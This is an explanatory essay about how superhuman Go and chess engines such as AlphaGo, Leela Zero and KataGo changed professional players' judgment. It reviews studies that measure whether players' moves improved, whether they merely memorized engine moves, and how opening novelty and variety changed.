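# Go and Chess Professionals' Judgment After Superhuman Engines

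## How engines overtook the professionals and how players study with them

Chess and Go are two-player board games in which both players see the whole position and chance plays no part. Both games have professionals, who live on prize money, appearance fees and teaching, and both have computer programs, called engines, that now play better than any human. Engines caught up with the best humans around 1997 in chess and in 2016 in Go, and professionals in both games now train with them every day. An engine gives a professional an answer that is nearly always better than her own, but very little explanation. Nearly thirty years of chess and ten of Go have produced a fair amount of evidence about how this affects human judgment.

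### Two kinds of decision

A chess player moves one of up to sixteen pieces on a board of 64 squares and wins by attacking the enemy king so that it cannot escape. An average position allows about 35 moves. The player picks a few promising ones and works through the replies to each and her own replies to those. When she stops calculating, she judges the resulting positions by who has more pieces, whose king is safer, and whose pawns are weak. Counting the pieces gives a rough assessment that is often good enough.

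Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones never move, but a group comes off the board once enemy stones fill every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Black goes first, which is an advantage, so White receives about seven points in compensation (komi). A weaker player can start with handicap stones on the board, and two are worth about 18 points. Go players read ahead as chess players do, but they choose from some 250 possible moves and can't judge the resulting position by counting pieces. Professionals have long relied for part of their judgment on joseki, standard corner sequences that players regard as fair to both sides.

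The Czech technology site SMARTmania's *Před ChatGPT byl AlphaGo* says a chess game lasts roughly 80 moves and a Go game 150. With 35 choices per move, there are about 10^123 possible chess games, and with 250 choices per move, about 10^360 possible Go games. No computer can search them all in either game, so a program, like a person, has to stop at some point and evaluate the position it has reached. In chess, the remaining pieces give a rough evaluation. In Go, as SMARTmania points out, every stone has the same worth, and the lead depends on which groups will live and which will connect. For decades, programs could not reliably determine which side was ahead.

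### From Deep Blue to KataGo

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997. People usually date the end of human supremacy from that match, which is a little early: Vladimir Kramnik, a later champion, still drew a match with the program Deep Fritz in 2002, before losing to it in 2006. The gap has since become absurd. Jacobs, in *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules*, puts Stockfish, the leading chess engine, at a rating of about 3653, nearly 800 points above the peak of Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best human player in history. Under the Elo rating system a player who is d points weaker expects to score 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)) per game, which for 800 points comes to about one point in a hundred games. (Engines earn their ratings mostly against other engines, so the figure is rough.)

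Go professionals stayed ahead of programs for much longer. By the early 2010s the best programs could beat top professionals only with a head start of four handicap stones. AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the very best professionals, 4–1 in Seoul. Lee's only win came in the fourth game, where his move 78 was decisive.

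AlphaGo's most famous move was move 37 of the second game, when it placed a stone diagonally above one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge. Conventional teaching held that such a stone gives the opponent too much territory underneath it, and according to Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, the professional commentators first took it for a mistake. DeepMind's engineers put the chance that a human would play it at one in 10,000. According to Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, that number came from a network within AlphaGo that had learned to predict strong human players' moves from about 30 million examples. AlphaGo's search used the same network to select moves to examine, and it chose move 37 despite the low probability.

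Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, calls the move decisive and writes that about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it, which is a lot to credit to one stone. The commentators changed their minds about the move although they had no argument for it from AlphaGo. The result of the game was probably the main reason.

A stronger version of AlphaGo won 60 games in a row against professionals online around the New Year of 2017, and that May it beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, 3–0. Later in 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which began with random play and learned only from games against itself. After three days of training, it beat an older version of AlphaGo 100–0. DeepMind then applied the same method to chess with AlphaZero, which beat the best specialised program of the time.

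Professionals could not study with AlphaGo itself, because DeepMind never released it. The first program of its kind that the public could run was Leela, which appeared in February 2017. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2021) compare professional moves before and after this first public release. That date marks the start of public access, but early Leela played at about the level of Europe's best players, well below a top professional. The first freely available engine that was clearly superhuman was Leela Zero, a public reconstruction of AlphaGo Zero that started in late 2017 and took months to become strong.

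KataGo, the open-source engine that most professionals and researchers now use, followed in 2019. Its American programmer, David Wu, reported in the paper introducing it that it reached Leela Zero's level with about a fifth of the self-play computation (Wu, 2019). KataGo became popular with players because it estimates the lead in points. Earlier engines displayed only a chance of winning, as the American Go teacher Nate Morse pointed out when Lantz interviewed him in *go lives*. Humans judge a Go game by counting points, so they could learn from KataGo at once.

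Handicap stones measure the present gap in Go better than ratings do. Morse says that FineArt, a Chinese engine, wins about nine in ten of its fast online games against professionals who start with two stones. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, did better in July 2026. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that he beat KataGo 2–1 with the same handicap, though Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) adds that KataGo had only 20 seconds a move. Some analysts had thought he might need six stones, which now looks like too many. Two stones are about right for Shin in slow games, but most other professionals need more in fast ones. Games without a handicap are one-sided, and Shin himself, in International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*, called winning one against AI currently impossible.

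### What an engine computes

David Wu explains the procedure in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an edited podcast interview. The core of the program is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose millions of settings come from training. The network takes a board position and returns a list of plausible next moves, each with a probability, and an estimate of each side's chance of winning. It does this in one pass, without reading ahead, which is the closest the program comes to a strong player's first glance.

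Then the search begins. The program plays out a promising move on an internal board, asks the network for the likely replies, plays one of those, and evaluates the position that results. It repeats this thousands of times. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* cites a figure of 26,000 variations in 20 seconds. To decide which move to try next, AlphaZero-type engines compute a score for each candidate, in a form close to this:

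Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average win rate of the move's continuations so far, P is the probability the network gave the move before the search, N is the total number of tries from this position, n is the number of tries of this move, and c is a constant. The first term favours moves that have worked, while the second favours moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried. The second term shrinks as the search tries the move more often.

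The estimate changes as results come in. Suppose the first ten tries of a move average 52 percent, but the search then finds a better reply for the opponent and the next ten average 44. The move's estimate falls to 48 percent, and the search starts to try other moves more often. A move with a tiny P can also come to be tried more often if its few early tries go well. When time runs out, the engine normally plays the move it has tried most.

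KataGo trains by playing a huge number of games against itself, using search to choose its moves. Its neural network then learns to predict the moves the search selected and which side won. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), a study of KataGo's weaknesses, estimates that training the program's later networks took the equivalent of over 15,000 days on a single high-end graphics processor.

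Given this history, the win rate is a forecast of how KataGo would fare against itself from the position on the board. A figure of 60 percent does not mean that a human professional would win six games in ten from there against another human, because the winning line may be one that no human would find. With perfect play, every Go position is already a win for one side or, under some rules, a draw. An evaluation of 70 percent therefore means, as Wu says, that the engine's forecast is still uncertain.

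The chess engine Stockfish uses a smaller evaluation network than Go engines do and searches vastly more positions. It usually shows its evaluation as an advantage measured in pawns. Players of both games see much the same output: a number, a preferred move and a likely continuation.

### A verdict without its grounds

An invented position shows how little an engine's display can explain. Black is to play at move 41 of an even game. One candidate is a quiet extension along the right side, which makes about ten points of territory and which any professional would consider. The other leans on a White stone in the upper left and lets White take some territory there. The screen shows Black with a 54 percent chance of winning and a half-point lead after the leaning move, but a 47 percent chance and a half-point deficit after the extension. Clicking on the leaning move brings up twelve further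 moves, in which White answers, Black pushes once more, White jumps out, and Black then turns to the right side, extending one line further than in the first candidate. The sequence ends there, with Black's chance of winning still at 54 percent.

A professional can memorize this in seconds. She can also reason that the stones at the upper left now give Black strength in the centre, so the wider extension is safe. That may well be true, but the exchange may equally have removed a good move for White in the corner, or made White's stones too heavy to abandon later. All three explanations fit the twelve moves on the screen, and they lead to different predictions only when the position changes. Suppose one White stone in the lower right stood a line closer to the edge, and the engine now ranked the plain extension first. A player who knew the right reason could have predicted the switch, but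 one who had memorized only the verdict would lean on the upper-left stone again and lose the seven percentage points she expected to gain.

The seven points also do not appear in the displayed line. The engine gets them by averaging over thousands of continuations, each of which ends in another estimate from the network, and the network's settings cannot be translated into Go terms.

When the question is whether a group of stones lives or dies, an engine's continuation shows the reason for its move, because a player can follow it to the end and see the stones come off the board. She can also try every defence that occurs to her and watch each one fail. A reader commenting on an essay by the writer Henrik Karlsson about Go after AlphaGo argued that these refutations help a learner a lot, even if they mostly train her pattern recognition. That seems right. A continuation explains less when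 it ends in a position that is only slightly better, and if Morse is correct, engines are strongest at judging such positions. He told Lantz that Shin reads ahead about as well as KataGo does, or better, but that no human can match KataGo's evaluation of the positions at the end of the reading. On that view, the part of an engine's skill that professionals most need to learn comes with the fewest explanations.

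### Studying with the blue spot

A Go professional's study session usually starts with a game she has just played. She loads the record into an analysis program, which plots the win rate over the course of the game, and goes to the places where it drops. There the program marks its first choice with a coloured disc, which Korean players call the blue spot. Segye Ilbo, a Seoul newspaper, reports that professional research now revolves around it. She compares the program's move with the one she played, steps through the continuation, then tries her own idea and looks at how many points it loses.

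Shin studies with KataGo every morning. Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2026), which reposts an MIT Technology Review report from Seoul, describes him at his computer tracing the blue spot. Live in the Future's *Labor & AI*, which draws on the same report, adds that he rearranges the stones to work out the reason for the move. The rearranging matters more than the tracing because it is the test that the invented position called for, which is to change something and see whether the verdict holds.

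Morse says he first predicts how a sequence of moves will change the score, then enters the moves into the program to check. He might expect Black to gain half a point and find that the score has fallen by three, which gives him something to explain. He considers it a bad habit to look at the program's answer before forming a question, and so to treat the game as an answer sheet.

Engines have displaced study with other players. An official of Korean Go's governing body told Segye Ilbo that before 2016, the best training was to play a professional and review the game together afterwards. Group study has since faded, and one long-standing research circle of professionals has declined. When a colleague recommended a move, the others could ask why and debate whether it was wrong. Chess has changed in the same way, and Jacobs describes engines there as sparring partners, opening laboratories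 and post-mortem analysts all at once.

Players may not consult an engine during a tournament game, so the records of games played over the board are useful evidence of what they can do unaided, whatever they learned at home. They don't work out every move on the spot, however. Chess masters often play their first 10 to 20 moves from memory, following lines that they checked with an engine beforehand. The value of the evidence also depends on how well the ban is enforced. Morse says cheating with engines is really prevalent in online Go, so games from unsupervised online events are much weaker evidence.

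### Better moves, reasons and errors

Commentators often cite a player's match rate, the share of moves that match the engine's first choice. Live in the Future reports a rate of 37.5 percent for Shin in the Korean league, against a professional average of 28.5 percent. His higher rate is not a clear measure of how much he has learned, because it could come from understanding, a very good memory, or a trained instinct that is neither. Discussions of "learning from engines" often conflate three questions that need separate answers: whether a player chooses better moves, whether they can explain why those moves are better, and whether they can tell when the engine is wrong.

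Game records can show whether players choose better moves, provided there is a good way to measure a move's quality. They give almost no evidence of why a player chose a move. To learn that, one has to ask her or, better, change the position and see whether her choice changes correctly. A player who cannot explain a move has not necessarily just memorized it. Wu, a strong amateur himself, describes Go as mostly snap pattern recognition and fuzzy judgment calls, and professionals relied on intuitions they could not put into words long before they had engines to copy. An explanation can also be fluent and false, as two of the three explanations of the leaning move were.

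KataGo does make errors. Husna (2024), in *Analysing KataGo*, tested the program on late-stage Go positions that an exact solver can work out completely, so the right answer can be proved. KataGo succeeded in 90.8 percent of its matches against the solver. Errors are much harder to establish in the ordinary middle of a game, where no such proof exists. According to Morse, Shin has sometimes told viewers in his commentaries that KataGo's recommendation is wrong and that a different move is correct. He may be right, but a viewer at home has little to go on except Shin's standing as a player.

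To catch an error of this kind, a player needs an independent standpoint, which is the ability to judge a position on grounds that don't come from the engine, and to do so well enough to notice when the engine is wrong. Disagreement alone doesn't count, since a beginner disagrees with KataGo on most moves. Letting the engine run for ten more minutes doesn't count either, although the suspicion that prompted it might.

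In Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, a post about KataGo's training, KataGo's creator recalls that modern engines all failed on a famous old Japanese problem, number 120 in the collection *Igo Hatsuyōron*. Thomas Redecker, co-author of a detailed analysis of the problem, had publicized several of the ways they went wrong. He could recognize these errors because he and his colleagues had studied the position in depth themselves and did not have to rely on an engine's evaluation.

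The usual measures of move quality, such as how often a player's moves match the engine's or how much win rate a move loses, assume that the engine's evaluation is correct. They therefore cannot detect a professional's ability to recognize the engine's errors, and they count it as a mistake when a professional correctly rejects the engine's top move.

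## Whether professional Go decisions improved after AlphaGo

Professional Go players choose better opening moves than they did before 2016, according to engine evaluations. Two research groups have scored professionals' recorded moves with an engine, and both found a clear improvement. It is less clear how much the improvement matters, because most of it is in the opening, where players can rely on memory, and because players learn from the same kind of engine that scores their moves.

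### Scoring 5.8 million moves

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, scored the first 60 moves of professional games played between 1950 and 2021, more than 5.8 million moves in all. (The first author is Minkyu Shin, a marketing researcher in Hong Kong, and not the player Shin Jin-seo.) For every position, KataGo picked its own best move, and the researchers compared that move's win rate with the win rate of the move the professional had actually played. From the difference they computed a Decision Quality Index, or DQI:

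DQI = 100 − (win rate of KataGo's best move − win rate of the move played)

If KataGo's best move gives Black a 54 percent chance of winning and Black's actual move gives 51 percent, the DQI is 97. KataGo's best move scores 100. Unlike the match rate, the index shows how large a mistake is. A move that lowers the chance of winning by half a percentage point scores 99.5 and one that lowers it by 20 points scores 80, but the match rate counts both as misses.

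The players in the database change over the decades, and some are better than others, so Shin and colleagues estimated the effect of each year after allowing for differences between individuals. In effect, they compared players with themselves in other years, with overlapping careers connecting one generation to the next.

The resulting line is nearly flat from 1950 to 2016 and climbs steeply afterwards. In each game, the researchers set apart the first move that produced a sequence not found in any earlier game in the database. After superhuman engines arrived, the average DQI rose by about 0.6 points for all the other moves and by more for the moves set apart.

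The flat stretch surprised the researchers, who had expected gradual progress. By KataGo's scoring, the changes professionals made to their openings between 1950 and 1990 mostly replaced one set of small errors with another, although professionals generally thought the newer ideas were better. The first ten moves were a slight exception, as their quality seems to have risen a little in the 1980s and then fallen back. Shin and colleagues suggest that players may have found better openings and then dropped them because they could not tell how good the openings were.

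Professionals' decision quality had been flat for 66 years before it rose, which also strengthens the case that engines caused the rise. A general improvement in training or talent would have had to begin in the same two years as AlphaGo and the first public engines. That is possible, but nobody has proposed a good candidate for such an improvement.

### Testing for plain copying

Players might have improved only by copying engine moves, without learning why those moves work. Shin and colleagues tested this memorization hypothesis against the quality scores in three ways.

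The researchers first excluded every move that matched KataGo's first choice, about 40 percent of the total. The remaining moves improved in much the same way as the full set, which suggests that professionals had learned more than how to reproduce the engine's first choices. One of two alternative explanations is that players also memorize the engine's second and third choices, which are often almost as good as the first in an opening.

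Memorizing the engine's moves can also lower the average loss among the moves that still differ from it. Suppose a player makes ten moves, of which four match the engine, three lose one percentage point each and three lose five. Her six non-matching moves lose three points on average. She then memorizes the engine's answers to the three positions where she lost five points, and learns nothing else. Seven of her moves now match, and the other three lose one point each. Copying alone has reduced the average loss among her non-matching moves from three points to one. Professionals' match rates rose after 2017, so some of the improvement in their non-matching moves could have come about this way.

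Shin and colleagues also looked separately at moves 21 to 60. More than half of the games had diverged from every recorded sequence before move 10, and 99 percent had by move 21, so in almost all games players could not have memorized the best moves for the positions that followed. Move quality still rose for moves 21 to 50, though the paper does not claim a rise for moves 51 to 60. This is good evidence that professionals were not reciting whole games from memory.

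A Go position can be new even when the players have memorized every local pattern in it. Players memorize joseki, which are standard sequences of moves in one corner. Someone who knows twelve patterns for each of the four corners can meet more than 20,000 different boards without seeing an unfamiliar corner. A competitive Go player makes this point in the blog post *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, using a practice game as an example. An online database of 80,000 games contained nothing like the game after move 7, but through move 36 both players had made only moves they had memorized in their local setting.

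In the remaining test, Shin and colleagues found that players' replies also improved after an opponent left the engine's line. Suppose Black and White each begin with KataGo's first choice, and Black then plays something else. Any sequence of perfect play that White had memorized ends there, so memorization alone would make White's reply no better than it would have been in 2010. Since these replies did improve, players evidently did more than memorize the engine's moves.

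The blog post responds that an early position usually offers more than ten moves that engines and professionals both rate about equally. An opponent who avoids the first choice has often just picked another line that everyone has studied. A player can also memorize how to punish a bad move, since an engine shows the best reply to any move. The test's results would be much harder to attribute to memorization if it kept only departures that lost the opponent several points and that no professional had played in that corner before.

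Professionals may have learned local shapes from engines and now use them on boards that neither they nor the engine had seen, which would fall somewhere between copying and understanding. Using the shapes well takes judgment, because the right pattern for one corner depends on the stones in the others, but a player can do it without knowing why the pattern works. Professionals used human joseki the same way for centuries, and it would be strange to say they weren't making decisions. Shin and colleagues claim only that memorization can't be the sole explanation, and they are right if memorization is defined strictly.

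### AlphaGo's games and the open engines

Professionals could study AlphaGo's games from March 2016, and from October 2017 they could also use Leela Zero to analyze positions of their own choosing. *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021) uses this 19-month gap to examine which of the two had helped. It uses Leela Zero to score 1.3 million moves that Korean professionals played between January 2014 and March 2020. A move's score is the win rate it loses compared with the engine's best move, which equals 100 minus the DQI. The average loss over whole games was 3.52 percentage points and the median was 1.68, so a minority of bad moves accounted for a large share of the total loss.

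The losses barely changed after AlphaGo's victory. They fell markedly after Leela Zero's release, but only in each player's first 50 moves, or about the first 100 moves of the game. From a player's 51st move to the 140th, they stayed about the same.

South Korea's conscription law supplied a comparison group. Men must serve for 18 to 24 months before they turn 29. Conscripted professionals can play in a tournament about once a month, but they have neither the time nor the computers to study seriously with an engine. Those who were serving when the engines came out showed no sustained improvement. In an earlier version of the study, Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, after October 2017 players with access to engines cut their average loss per move by 0.278 percentage points more than the conscripts did. Between AlphaGo's win and Leela Zero's release,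 the difference was 0.076 points, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

Conscripts lack practice as well as engines, so military service itself might explain the 0.278-point difference. Shin and colleagues checked this with players who served in 2015, before any strong engine existed, and found no measurable effect of service on move quality. Because the sample was fairly small, service could still account for part of the difference, but probably not all of it.

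This study comes closer to having a real control group than any other in the literature, and its result makes it hard to argue that engines had nothing to do with the rise. The claim that AlphaGo's own games taught professionals nothing is less well supported. The 0.076 estimate has a margin of error of about 0.26 in either direction, so it doesn't rule out a gain as large as the later one. The nearly unchanged curve for 2016 and 2017 is better evidence for this claim.

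Shin and colleagues say that open engines succeeded where AlphaGo's games had not because AlphaGo revealed only its actions, while Leela Zero revealed its reasoning, though "reasoning" overstates what an engine displays. Practice is a simpler explanation. DeepMind published 50 games that AlphaGo had played against itself, and professionals debated them heatedly but had no way to settle their disagreements. With Leela Zero, a player could try any move in any position, see within seconds how much it lowered her chance of winning, and repeat this thousands of times. Pattern learning on that scale might work even if she never understood a single continuation. Both explanations predict an improvement that starts when the open engines arrive, so the timing can't be used to tell which is right.

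### Which players gained, and in which part of the game

The other large study, *How does artificial intelligence improve human decision‐making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025), covers professionals from all the main Go countries but only the openings of their games. It used Leela Zero to score the first 30 moves of 24,973 major games from 2015 to 2019, a total of 749,190 moves by 1,241 players. Before February 2017, a professional's move lost 2.47 percentage points on average. Afterwards, the average loss was 0.756 points (30.5 percent) smaller. Players also chose the engine's top move more often.

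February 2017 is an awkward dividing line. Choi and colleagues describe that month's version of Leela as already better than the best professionals, but it was too weak to have taught them much. Their second calculation, which lets the gain change over time, makes more sense. It gives an improvement of 0.22 points in the first full quarter after the release, and about 0.12 points more with each later quarter. On those figures, most of the gain came after Leela Zero arrived, which agrees with the Korean results. AlphaGo's 60 online wins around New Year 2017 may have contributed to the small early gain.

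Younger players gained more. In a 2021 draft of the study, Choi and colleagues report that professionals under 28 improved by 0.21 to 0.27 points more per move than older ones. In a three-way split by age, those under 20 gained 0.30 points more than those of 30 and over, and those in their twenties gained 0.20 points more. The improvement that teenage professionals make even without an engine is probably not the main cause, because the difference between young and old was not growing before 2017 and grew soon afterwards.

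Players in China and South Korea improved by 0.23 to 0.32 points more than players in Japan. Choi and colleagues treat Japan as the country that took less interest in engines, partly because people there searched Google for "AlphaGo" far less often. Google searches are an odd measure of interest in mainland China, where Google is blocked, but AlphaGo also played its two major matches in South Korea and China, which gives the classification some support. In the published version, they add that players of every level improved and that weaker players had larger marginal gains. This is roughly what one would expect, since weaker players had more errors to remove.

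None of these comparisons includes a group that didn't use engines, since older and Japanese professionals used them too. Choi and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that it makes their estimates too small, because engines were also improving the comparison groups' play. The argument holds if the groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate, and the trends before 2017 suggest that they would have.

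The draft also covers play beyond the opening. Younger players' extra gain averages 0.209 points per move over the first 30 moves and 0.053 over the first 180. These averages imply an extra gain of about 0.02 points per move over moves 31 to 180, or (180 × 0.053 − 30 × 0.209) / 150, which is about a tenth of the figure for the opening.

Choi and colleagues offer repetition as a plausible explanation for the steep drop after the opening. A professional who plays 100 practice games against an engine sees similar openings 100 times but each middle-game position only once, because the games diverge. A general grasp of what the engine values should carry over to positions she has seen only once much better than patterns would, so the drop favours the view that players mostly learned patterns.

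Large errors also became rarer. Choi and colleagues counted moves that lowered the player's chance of winning by at least ten percentage points, and found 0.15 to 0.50 fewer of them per game. The drop caused by a player's worst mistake shrank by four to seven points. The main data set contains exactly 30 moves from each game, so these figures, too, probably describe openings.

### An engine as the yardstick

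Every number so far depends on an engine's evaluations, and the players had been training with that engine or a closely related one. Some of the measured improvement might therefore come from players switching to moves the engine rates higher, without playing any better. Suppose KataGo gives one opening move a win rate of 54.0 percent and another 53.4 percent. If professionals all switch from the second move to the first, their DQI for that move rises by 0.6 points, about the average gain in the 2023 study. But that difference may be within the engine's error, and no human could demonstrate that the first move is better.

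KataGo scored the moves in the 2023 study, and Leela Zero scored the others. Using two engines helps only a little, because both were trained by much the same method and may well favor the same moves and make the same mistakes.

The decline in large errors is harder to explain as a change in taste. When a move lowers the estimated chance of winning by ten percentage points, a strong player can often see what is wrong with it after checking the engine's analysis, and other engines usually rate it as a mistake too. Engines also beat every professional in even games, so choosing moves closer to theirs probably helps at least a little.

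Game results, which no engine determines, provide some evidence that the scores reflect how well people play against each other. In the Korean data, Shin and colleagues compared winners with losers over the early and middle game. Winners lost 3.43 percentage points per move on average and losers 3.88, a small but very consistent difference.

Shin and colleagues also checked their measure on a cheating case. In September 2020, a 13-year-old professional used an engine in an online tournament game, as she later confessed. Her moves in that game lost 1.02 points on average, compared with 2.35 in her 51 other games. This shows that the measure detects engine moves, but it can't show that a player whose unaided moves resemble an engine's has become stronger.

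Game results would be better evidence, but ratings are relative, so if all professionals improve together, their ratings don't change. Comparing groups of players partly avoids this problem. In their draft, Choi and colleagues estimate that young players' chance of winning a game was about three percentage points higher after the release, and their analysis links the rise to better moves and fewer errors. Young players tend to rise through the ranks anyway, which is a greater concern for this estimate than for move quality because they checked earlier trends in move quality but not in wins.

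An outside test would have professionals play a fixed opponent. Shin Jin-seo's two-stone match with KataGo in 2026 was such a test, but no professional took it in 2015, so there is no earlier result to compare with his.

### The case for a minimal effect

*Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, a post by a competitive player, accepts that the DQI measures more or less what it should, but still concludes that engines have had very little effect on how well professionals play. The argument starts from which moves were measured. In a typical tournament game, the author makes no more than five to ten real decisions before move 60 and plays the rest from memory, and those early decisions rarely decide the game. The post argues that professionals improved in these early moves but not in the later ones that decide games, so they must have copied the engine's patterns without understanding them well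 enough to use later on. This claim concerns the average, since the author knows individual players who have clearly become stronger with engines.

The post also describes a flaw in the DQI. Losing a point of territory can greatly reduce a player's chance of winning in a close game but barely changes it when one side is far ahead. A player whose chance of winning is already down to 10 percent cannot lose 15 percentage points on a mistake. Because games tend to start close and become one-sided, the index makes opening errors look worse than they are. The author concedes that this matters little when one compares the same stage of the game across years, as the studies mostly do.

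Part of the post's case rests on misreading the 2021 study as finding improvement only up to move 60 of the game. Shin and colleagues numbered each player's moves separately, and the improvement ran to each player's 50th move, or about move 100 of the game. The misreading is easy to make because their 2023 paper cites the 2021 result as the reason for stopping at move 60. The separate numbering also explains why the 2021 graph seemed to show the worst play between moves 30 and 60, which puzzled the post's author, who expected the hardest decisions to come after move 60. Those numbers correspond to roughly moves 60 to 120 of the game, which fits that expectation.

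(The two studies by Shin and his co-authors still don't quite fit together. The 2021 results imply a gain at moves 51 to 60 of the game, while the 2023 paper reports one only up to move 50. They used different engines, and the earlier study covered only Koreans, but neither fact obviously explains it.)

Professionals may also have improved slightly in the later middle game, even though they lose as much win rate per move there as before. If both players now open better, their games should be closer at move 100 than they used to be, and each lost point lowers the win rate more in a close game. The same loss of win rate may therefore correspond to slightly fewer lost points. Nobody has measured this, although KataGo's score estimates would make it easy.

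A good part of the objection still stands after these corrections. Neither group found much improvement after the opening patterns end, even though the Korean professionals had had open engines for almost two and a half years. But the post goes too far in treating this as proof of shallow learning, because middle-game fighting depends heavily on reading ahead, and a player could understand an engine's openings thoroughly without calculating any better at move 120.

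### How large the gain is

The blog post's figures can be used to convert win rates into points. On an empty board, the author's home engine gives White a 60 percent chance of winning with 7.5 points of compensation and 44 percent with 6.5, so one point early in an even game is worth about 16 percentage points of win rate. Multiplying each study's gain per move by the number of moves it covers gives a rough estimate of how much less a player now loses over those moves.

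| Study | Moves covered, per player | Gain per move (percentage points) | Total gain (percentage points) | Approximate points on the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues, 2025 | First 15 | 0.756 | 11 | 0.7 |
| Shin and colleagues, 2023 | First 30 | About 0.6 | 18 | 1.1 |
| Shin and colleagues, 2020 | First 50, relative to conscripts | 0.278 | 14 | 0.9 |

The conversion is crude because the value of a point changes during a game and the conversion rate came from a single home computer. Still, all three results are around one point per player per game. Two handicap stones are worth about 18 points, so the improvement closes a small fraction of the gap between professionals and engines. Scientific American wrote that the improvement was maybe not enough to beat engines consistently, which understates how far behind professionals remain.

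The researchers and their critic are largely describing the same small gain, but its apparent size depends on the comparison. It removes 30 percent of what professionals used to lose in their first 15 moves. Over a whole game, a Korean professional makes about 108 moves and loses 3.5 percentage points on each, or about 380 in total. A saving of 11 to 18 points is 3 to 5 percent of that total.

A one-point advantage is useful because professionals sometimes win by half a point. It would raise the chance of winning by 16 percentage points in a game between two engines, but it does so by less between humans, because larger mistakes later in the game often erase it. A professional from 2019 playing her 2015 self would enter the middle game about a point ahead. Against her actual opponents, who had studied with the same engines, she would be roughly level.

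## New moves and shrinking variety in Go openings

Professionals made most of this gain in the opening, where they have also changed which moves they play. Shin and colleagues found that games now diverge from all earlier games sooner than they used to. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, found that players have settled on a small number of corner patterns. Both results can be true because the first compares each game with the games before it, while the second compares games from the same year with each other.

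### When a game becomes new

Chess players have long noted the move at which a game first departs from all known games. In their 2023 study, Shin and colleagues identified this move in the Go games in their database and subtracted its number from 60, the last move they examined, to get what they call the Novelty Index. A game that first departs from all earlier games at move 10 has an index of 50, and one that does so at move 15 has an index of 45.

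The index should drift downwards even if players stay equally inventive, because every game adds a sequence to the record and later games need more moves to reach a sequence that isn't already there. It did drift downwards for decades, then jumped after 2016 and 2017. Shin and colleagues found a similar rise with a different measure of novelty.

The index measures only timing. It counts at most one novel move per game, and nearly every game has one before move 60, so games from 2019 have theirs earlier than games from 1979 but don't have more of them. A novel move at move 8 scores 52 whether it is a brilliant idea, a careless slip, or an ordinary move that happens to have no precedent on that exact board.

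### The cost of a new move

Shin and colleagues tested whether the new moves were good by comparing their quality scores (the DQI) with those of all other moves, before and after the engines arrived. They adjusted for differences between players and between stages of the opening. The table shows the results relative to an ordinary move before the engines.

| | Other moves | First new move of the game |
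|---|---|---|
| Before the engines | 0 | −0.608 |
| After the engines | +0.598 | +0.505 |

Before the engines, the first move that departed from previously recorded games was about 0.61 points worse than other moves. Afterwards it was about 0.09 points worse (0.598 − 0.505). Given the standard errors, the remaining gap is probably real, but it hardly matters in practice.

After the engines' wins, novel moves improved by 1.11 points and already known moves by 0.60. Scientific American's *AI’s Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing* reported that novel moves contributed more to decision quality than known moves did. Novel moves started from a lower level, so their larger improvement does not mean they had become the better moves.

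The phrase "known moves" is also misleading, because the comparison group includes every move after the first new one, and players made those moves in positions without precedent. If a game becomes new at move 10, the group contains nine known moves and 50 unprecedented ones. The old penalty therefore applied specifically to the first move that departed from recorded games. When nobody had tried a move in a familiar position, it was often because the move was worse. With an engine, a player can test such a move before playing it for prize money, which would remove the penalty whether or not she understands why the move works.

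The new move accounts directly for only about 3 percent of the improvement over the first 60 moves of a game. The gains in the table add up to 59 × 0.598 + 1.113, or about 36.4 points, and the new move contributes 1.113 of them. A good new move doesn't raise the scores of later moves either, because the DQI scores each position separately. Novelty may still have helped indirectly, for instance if players who experiment also learn more from their study. The title of the 2023 study suggests that play improved "by increasing novelty", but Shin and colleagues are more cautious in their discussion, where they leave the question of whether novelty caused the improvement to future research.

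### Whether players copied the new moves

Players could have seen all these new moves in an engine's analysis. In the first of two tests of this possibility, Shin and colleagues kept only the games whose first new move differed from KataGo's top choice, and the Novelty Index still jumped. Copying KataGo's top move therefore can't explain the whole increase.

The reader's comment under Karlsson's essay describes one way such moves could arise. Strong players play out the line the engine avoided and look for the move that makes it fail. A player who studies this way will learn when the engine's second or third choice works, and may prefer it.

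But copied ideas can also raise the index in this test. Suppose professionals take up an engine's idea at move 6 that nobody had played before. After a few months the idea is no longer new, but only a few dozen games contain it. The next game to use it will depart from all earlier games by about move 10, whereas a game on an old line with thousands of precedents might not have done so until move 16. The move that departs from them can be ordinary and need not be KataGo's first choice. The engine's idea has then raised the index by six points, but the test counts the increase under this later move, which did not come from an engine.

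For the other test, Shin and colleagues had a superhuman engine play against itself and added 600,000 of its moves to the record, dated just before the engines arrived. If professionals had been replaying lines from their engines at home, many of those lines would now have counted as old and the jump would have shrunk, but the trend hardly changed.

This is better evidence, but its strength depends on how much of an engine's repertoire the added games contain. At 60 moves each, they amount to about 10,000 games. If every position offers even two good moves, there are over 8,000 sequences by move 13 and over a million by move 20, so 10,000 games can thoroughly cover the lines the engine plays most for only about the first dozen moves. That is still useful, since more than half of all games depart from the recorded games before move 10.

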